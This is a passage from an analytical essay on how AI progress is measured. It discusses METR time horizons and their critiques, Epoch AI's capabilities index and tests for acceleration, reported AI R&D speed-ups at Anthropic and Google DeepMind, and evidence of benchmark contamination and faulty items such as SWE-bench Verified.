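In one of the note's experiments, the author changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. Of the curves compared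 in the note, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results it had not been fitted to.

METR responded to saturation in November 2026 by publishing results on new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

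A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than the original 7 months but longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for the period since 2024. Because the tasks changed both times, neither the earlier fall from 109 to 89 days nor the rise to 110 shows that the pace of progress changed. In all of these estimates, recent growth is well above the long-run rate.

The update also included work that calls for judgment, at which the models were weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the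 data on such tasks so far cover far fewer years than the data behind the main trend.

### Few tasks, with public topics

*How to game the METR plot* objects that much of the excitement about AI in 2025 rested on 14 tasks. The frontier horizon that year was between 1 and 4 hours, and the original test had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of 1 to 2 hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because its failures on every task between 2 and 4 hours pulled the curve down. There were only six tasks in that range, and most were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been reluctant to train its models in cybersecurity.

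METR's staff largely accept this point for single models. In METR's reply to misreadings, the author admits to having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But the author defends the long-run slope, which depends on tasks whose lengths span a factor of about 10,000. On this view, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one, and I think that is right.

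The post also argues that companies could raise their scores by training on similar tasks, because METR has published a description of every HCAST task. METR has made the full text and solutions of about 15% of its tasks public, and its March note recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. This drop came almost entirely from the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one of them, although Opus 4.5 had failed every run. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

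This check covers leaked tasks better than it covers training on similar tasks. A company that wants a better coding model will train it on automatically scored coding problems whether or not it is thinking about METR's chart. The METR author concedes that this makes it hard to build a scored test that doesn't overestimate performance on real work.

The post also objects that fitting a logistic curve makes steady exponential growth an almost automatic result. A METR employee replied in the comments that fitting a quite different curve still gave exponential growth. Another commenter used only the results near each model's 50% point and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The employee attributed the exponential growth to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise by a roughly constant amount each year.

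Another commenter raised a better objection that follows from that explanation. By this commenter's figures, o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70% and Opus 4.5 scored 75%, yet Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The dramatic growth comes from converting scores into hours, and the commenter doubted that a programmer who passes 75% of the tasks is three times as good as one who passes about 65%. METR doesn't claim this either. In its reply to misreadings, METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double how much work people can automate. The horizon measures the length of tasks, so working out how much a doubling is worth requires other evidence.

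### Uncertain human times

The horizon can only be as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it, and these are rough. METR's March note estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. These errors probably make the best models' horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high. One correction suggests lowering those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

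Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up on a task after 5 hours, it would probably take that person more than 5 hours to finish, yet METR discards the attempt. It does so because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

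This follows from the formula, because if every human time is too long by a factor of 2, every horizon is too. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler describes one that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

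### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line relating log human time to difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, which they required never to fall and to have the same shape for every model.

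The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the bend was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split METR's 79 families of tasks into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups at a time and predicted the results on the fifth. The spline did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the spline's horizon estimates for a few of these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

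Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to a length of time, and the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of the length of task a model can do. This makes the overall trend more believable but gives less reason to take the horizons literally as hours, especially for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons lie in the flat stretch. Tasks longer than those in the test could also have flat or steep stretches, which a chart that assumes a straight line would not show.

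### Horizons in other kinds of work

Kwa and Cheng applied the method to other fields for METR in 2025. Across nine benchmarks, the median doubling time was about 4 months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. The horizons themselves differed far more than their doubling times. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at making out what was on it.

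The method doesn't work for every kind of task. For questions about videos, Kwa and Cheng found little relation between how long humans take and whether models succeed, and without that relation a time horizon means very little. OpenAI found something similar on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job, which should roughly follow the hours it takes, did not correlate with whether a model could do it.

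Other researchers have copied METR's method. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8, on a set of machine-learning problems between June 2023 and February 2026. This is close to METR's 4.3 months (131 days) for the period since 2023. The horizons themselves differ more. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 38 hours on WeirdML and about 12 hours on METR's tasks, while GPT-4 had 24 minutes on WeirdML and less than 4 minutes on METR's. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which computes horizons for mathematical programming puzzles, likewise treats a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, dependent on the choice of people and tasks. A horizon in hours therefore needs to be reported with the name of the test. Doubling times agree somewhat better across tests, though they still range from 2.5 to 17 months.

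The largest gap is between test tasks and the work that AI companies give their own models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated frontier horizon for September 1, 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated.

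Naam's figure of 26.7 hours was converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some may also come from whose time the companies count. If they count the time of staff who know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference METR found between maintainers and contractors would shorten the internal horizons considerably. But even a factor of 18 would leave a sevenfold gap, and METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks suggests that much of it is real.

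## Combined indexes and the question of acceleration

METR had to introduce harder tasks twice in 2026 because the old ones were becoming too easy for new models. Most benchmarks have the same problem. A test that was hard for GPT-3.5 in 2022 is trivial for current models, and GPT-3.5 would score close to zero on the tests that challenge them, so one benchmark rarely gives useful results for both. Epoch AI's solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and does not require every model to have taken every test.

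### One scale from many incomplete tests

The ECI uses item response theory, but assigns a difficulty and a discrimination to each benchmark instead of each question. In this invented example, three models have taken two benchmarks, both with a discrimination of 1.

| Model | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | no result |
| Middle | 88% | 50% |
| New | no result | 88% |

The middle model's log-odds of success are 2 on X and 0 on Y, so Y is 2 units harder than X. The old model's log-odds on X are 0, which puts it 2 units below the middle model. The new model's log-odds on Y are 2, which puts it 2 units above the middle model. The new model is therefore 4 units better than the old one, although the two were not tested on any of the same benchmarks.

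This result depends heavily on the middle model. If its training data included some of X's questions and it would otherwise have scored only 73%, the real gap between the old and new models would be 3 units. In the actual index, many models connect the benchmarks, so one contaminated score has less effect. Contamination that affects most models of the same period would still distort the trend.

The ECI has the same two reference points as Epoch AI's mathematics scale, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025), so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. A point doesn't correspond to any number of hours or dollars, and a model that is 10 points higher than another may have a much higher percentage score on one benchmark and a barely higher one on another benchmark.

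Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes these scores.

| Model | Release | Score | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
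| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

The older scores are much less certain than the newer ones. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose 24 points in 29 months, or about 10 points a year. The rate would be 7 points a year if GPT-4's true score were at the top of its interval, and 15 if it were at the bottom. Claims that progress has accelerated depend on comparing a recent rate with an earlier one, which is calculated from these uncertain scores.

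### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. But a line that can bend nearly always fits past data better than a straight one, because it can bend to follow chance errors as well as real changes. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore tested how well different curves predicted results they had not been fitted to.

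The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first result, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate |
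|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and all others | Can differ between the two groups, with a jump between them |
| Piecewise line | A straight line with at most one bend | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
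| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the later results. Then they added one result at a time, refitting the curves each time, until they had used all the data. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their prediction errors over the six months following each fit. To check whether the top-ranked curve had come first by chance, they left out individual results, or blocks covering a tenth of the data, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these reruns also counted as one of the best.

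On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the first, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. In the fitted lines, reasoning models started with a one-off jump in ability and then improved about 2 to 3 times as fast as other models.

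WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. Progress on it was still fast, with time horizons doubling every 4.8 months. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual rules may explain the steady pace. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on working under such limits. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change in pace.

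The success of the reasoning split is limited evidence about the cause of the acceleration. This curve benefits from hindsight, because someone forecasting in early 2024 could not have known that a new kind of model was about to arrive. Within the same few months, companies also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI sped up in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The data are probably too sparse to date the change that precisely, and they can't single out one cause.

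### Why several curves fit

On individual measures, several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split. The invented scores below show how this can happen. The piecewise line rises by 6 points a year for 18 months and then by 14 points a year. The quadratic and the hyperbola match its scores at the start, at 18 months and at three years.

| Years since start | Piecewise line | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
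|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 124.5 | 123 | 123.8 |
| 1.5 | 129 | 129 | 129 |
| 2.25 | 139.5 | 138 | 136.9 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 3.5 | 157 | 159.7 | 165 |
| 4 | 164 | 170.7 | 192 |
| 5 | 178 | 196.7 | 570 |

Over the first three years the curves stay less than 3 points apart, which is smaller than the uncertainty in most ECI scores. Half a year later, the quadratic is still less than 3 points above the piecewise line, but the hyperbola is 8 points above it, so later data should soon show whether the hyperbola or the piecewise line is wrong. By year 5 the three forecasts are far apart, and three months after that the hyperbola reaches infinity. Epoch AI's data can therefore show that a constant rate fits badly, but not whether the rate rose once or is still rising.

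### Faster progress at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small METR team examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes scores for models the company has not released.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

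When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two possible explanations METR offered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that the figure of 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poorer guide to real progress.

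METR was much less sure of the cause. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But the team had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's employees disagreed among themselves. Readers can't examine the case in detail, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had access to this evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

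If AI is the main cause, it must be helping researchers a great deal, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra computing power, research work then has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of 2 to 3. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

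In informal polls, some Anthropic employees put the speed-up at as much as 12 times, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to her own figure. METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. It also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. The match is therefore only weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

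The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in a comment on METR's report (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). The acceleration of 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, perhaps because large-scale training for reasoning produced gains later at Anthropic, the industry has not doubled its pace twice. Few people credited AI assistants with the 2024 acceleration, because the assistants were not yet good enough, so the same kind of change a year later need not be due to them.

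It is also possible that much of the acceleration was a single jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how far this model moved Anthropic's ECI scores in two months, and raises the concern that the gain was the start of a faster trend rather than a temporary boost. Even a temporary boost could explain part of METR's result. On METR's chart, the AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. At that earlier rate, eight months of progress is 10 points. If the index gained those 10 points in two months and rose at the earlier rate for the other ten, it would gain 22.5 points over the year, or 1.5 times the earlier rate.

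The unreleased models are the main evidence against a jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump alone could explain the results of the public models but not those of the later internal ones. The data may still reflect both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same models. If so, they add less new information than two separate models would.

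### No significant acceleration at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the laboratory's own work. It also found that AI is taking over some components of this research and development, but that humans remain involved.

The two companies may have progressed differently, for instance by speeding up at different times. But the results also measure different things. METR's figure of 1.9 describes scores on an index, while Google DeepMind's finding is about the research process as a whole. Google DeepMind also assessed itself, while Anthropic gave access to an outside team. And reasonable analyses of Anthropic's data give figures as low as 1.1, which might not count as a significant acceleration either.

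On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster launch schedule. This seems to conflict with the October report, but AI could do a lot of useful work without speeding up the whole process much, if the steps that still need people limit the overall speed. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster.

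### Release dates and apparent speed

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead has lasted about seven weeks, and o1's lead of just over three months is the second-longest on record.

Most of this apparently huge acceleration could come from having more competitors. Suppose the best possible model improves by 12 points a year. If one company releases a model each January, there is one new leader a year, with a gain of 12 points. If six companies take turns, so that a new model comes out every two months, there are six new leaders a year, with a gain of 2 points each. The frontier rises by 12 points a year in both cases. The Decoder likewise notes that the gains between leaders have become smaller as well as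 more frequent.

But a change in the release schedule can affect the measured rate for a while. The best public model is on average half a year, or 6 points, behind what companies could release if there is one release a year, but only a month, or 1 point, behind if there is one every two months. Switching from yearly releases to one every two months therefore adds 5 points to the frontier once, which an analyst could mistake for faster progress.

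Having more models also raises the top score by chance. If ten models are equally good and their scores have independent errors that are typically 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Some changes of leader are probably noise. In the scores above, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.8 points, but both scores have uncertainty intervals more than 12 points wide.

One company's releases can be especially misleading. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a different combined index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 23 points more than Google's previous model above the Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) adds that Google had not released such a model for more than seven months. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had already scored 41, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53. Gemini 4 Argon therefore beat Google's best previous score in that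 comparison by 12 points and did not move the industry's frontier.

Epoch AI took release schedules into account in its April study. The researchers estimated scores for the days between releases. They also calculated prediction errors both by day and by release, so that months with many releases would not count for more. Their main conclusions stayed the same, so more frequent releases probably don't explain the acceleration they found in 2024.

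### The weight of coding and mathematics

A combined index can follow progress for longer than most single tests, because new benchmarks can replace old ones as they saturate. It is also less sensitive to a few unusual tasks, because a weakness on one benchmark has less effect on a score that combines many. By contrast, six cybersecurity-heavy tasks could lower Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon.

The choice of benchmarks can change both the rate and the apparent acceleration. Suppose that models improve by 10 points a year in coding and mathematics and by 4 in everything else, and that the first rate then doubles to 20 while the second stays at 4. If three quarters of the benchmarks test coding and mathematics, the yearly gain in their simple average goes from 8.5 points to 16, an increase of about 1.9 times. If only a quarter do, it goes from 5.5 to 8, or about 1.5 times. Both averages are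 correct, but neither shows that progress in other kinds of work, such as translation and nursing, did not speed up.

This concern applies to Epoch AI's findings. The three measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Companies can therefore use reinforcement learning to improve their models in these subjects, and have deliberately done so. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The organization would like to include more subjects, but few benchmarks have results for models from a long enough period.

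## Comparisons of old and new questions: leaked answers, faulty items and changing test conditions

Many of the benchmarks behind a combined index are public, so new models may have trained on the questions. Suppose a model can solve a share p of a test unaided and has memorised the answers to a random share c of the questions. Its score is p + c(1 − p), because memory adds marks only on questions the model would otherwise fail. If p is 50% for an older model and 60% for a newer one, and neither has seen the test, the score rises by 10 points. If only the newer model has memorised a fifth of the answers, the score rises by 18 points, from 50% to 68%. If both have, it rises by 8 points, from 60% to 68%.

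A leak exaggerates progress only while the leak is growing, and a constant leak makes progress look slightly slower than it is. One large leak looks like a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, which could mislead anyone looking for acceleration.

Researchers can measure the effect by writing new questions of the same kind and giving both the old and new questions to an older and a newer model, as in this invented example.

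| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 58% |
| Newer model | 85% | 75% |
| Gain | 25 points | 17 points |

Apart from chance error, about 8 points of the gain on the old questions come from familiarity with the test. If both models had scored 10 points lower on the new questions, the gain would be the same on both sets, and the new questions might just be harder. Most of the studies below compare models from one period, not successive ones. They can show that scores are inflated but provide much less evidence about the rate of change.

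### How a test comes to reward familiarity

Test questions can enter training data by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, and training sets with similar questions and answers. Some developers also include test questions on purpose. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies doesn't solve the problem, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and text written by other models can still point to the answer.

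*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately leaked benchmarks into training data. They trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The second copy scored 10.8 points higher on average across those benchmarks. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, gained 18.7 points. The leak therefore produced more than half the gain of the much larger clean dataset, with about a hundredth of the data.

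Training on tasks that merely resemble the test can also make a benchmark overstate progress in the wider field, as critics of METR's chart worried. Memorizing answers helps even more when the answer key has errors, as on MMLU, because the errors limit what a model can score by answering correctly. Any gains above that limit come from having seen the key or guessed its mistakes.

### Old and new questions side by side

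In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested models on GSM1k, newly written arithmetic problems that imitate GSM8K, a popular public set of grade-school problems. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites a study in which adding one irrelevant clause to existing questions lowered scores by up to 65%. The drop may reflect careless reading more than memorization, since the clause makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original.

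*SWE-rebench* (2025) continuously collects programming tasks and records when each one appeared, so testers can compare a model's results on tasks from different months. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on tasks from March and April 2025 than on those from January. This is weak evidence for or against leaked answers, because tasks also vary in difficulty from month to month.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested two models on 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have memorised answers to the original tasks, even though DeepSWE was supposed to be hard to memorise because its makers wrote all 113 tasks from scratch, according to *TestJack* (2026).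 But the changed tasks may also be harder, and results for two models can't separate these explanations.

Qin and colleagues compared successive versions of one model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which checks work with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, yet Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi-K3 on 6. Because the leak grew between versions, it exaggerates the rate of improvement, although the counts don't show how many points it added.

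Qin and colleagues also studied four base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After answering a test question, some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval along with their official solutions, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

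The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. DeepSeek's average fell from 78.0 to 76.5.

This penalty is too harsh to estimate ability, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, and its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2% when those questions were counted as wrong. All 17.2 points came from the other 19.9% of questions, so it got about 86% of those right. The recitations prove that the questions leaked, but they don't show whether the leak added only a few points or ERNIE had also learned from questions it didn't recite.

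*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested for leaked questions in another way, by hiding part of each question and asking Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill it in. All three succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. Some of the new questions had patterns that made the hidden part guessable, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model had seen the question.

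### A private bank of 220,000 questions

In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 60 models from June 2023 to December 2025 on questions they kept private. They began with 78,009 exam questions from Chinese universities, about two thirds of them from postgraduate entrance exams. They used a language model to expand these to more than 220,000, for example by splitting a four-option question into four questions, each about whether one option is right.

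Each model answers 1,000 questions in Chinese, about 100 in each of ten disciplines, usually within a week of its release. The system draws a new sample for every run and does not reuse questions. GPT-4o marks each response from 0 to 3 against the correct answer, and the researchers convert the total to a score out of 100. A wrong answer with a partly reasonable explanation earns 1 mark, so a model could in principle score 33 without getting anything right. GPT-4o's marks agreed closely with those of human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

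OpenAI's models show the general pattern.

| Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.9 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 (original) | 62.0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.6 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 1.55 |
| o1 | 87.5 | 1.94 |
| GPT-5 | 87.9 | 1.98 |

Leaks are unlikely to explain such a large rise on private questions, so the early progress was probably real, at least for Chinese exam knowledge. The later plateau is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues find that models converge on a ceiling of about 90 and attribute it to fundamental limits of current designs. But ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro scored 93.7, and the marking seems to lower some models' scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.4, below the older DeepSeek-V3 at 90.4, partly because it buried correct answers in long discussions. Faulty questions could also produce a ceiling.

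The evidence that the private bank was free of leaks is also weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. To check for leaks, they hid parts of 1,000 questions and gave six models three attempts to fill them in.

| Model | C-Eval (public) | AGIEval, Chinese (public) | Private bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 224 | 248 | 179 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 136 | 153 | 80 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 117 | 105 | 76 |
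| Qwen3-32B | 72 | 77 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 86 | 48 |
| o3-mini | 45 | 74 | 75 |

Most models completed more of the public questions than of the private ones, but o3-mini did not. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 179 private questions. It may have guessed them or seen the original exams, which the researchers did not write.

Another weakness of the study as a measure of the rate is that its question bank grew over the 30 months, so later models answered questions from a different pool, with no reused questions as anchor items. The published relative scores can't correct for a change in difficulty, because they divide every model's score by Doubao's 93.67.

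### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real bug or missing feature from one of 12 open-source Python projects, then checks its code with hidden tests. OpenAI published the 500 tasks in August 2024 after experts had screened them for faults, and the set became a standard measure of progress in coding. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company checked whether the small gain was due to the models or the test.

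At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. One test called a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.

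The 59.4% figure applies only to hard tasks. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%.

Models had prior knowledge of some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one, it reasoned that a later version of the software had probably added a parameter that wasn't mentioned in the task. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

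Scores have since risen well above 84%. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in an independent test in July. If that test used the same 500 tasks, Opus 5 failed only about 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those passes may come from good guesses about what programmers usually do. But a rise from 81% to 97% on this benchmark is poor evidence of how much better models became at programming in those months.

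Other tests in the benchmark are too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that generated stricter tests for 251 of the 500 tasks. The scores of the top five systems fell by 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Correct work that fails and wrong work that passes partly cancel out in the total score, but there is no reason for them to cancel equally for every model.

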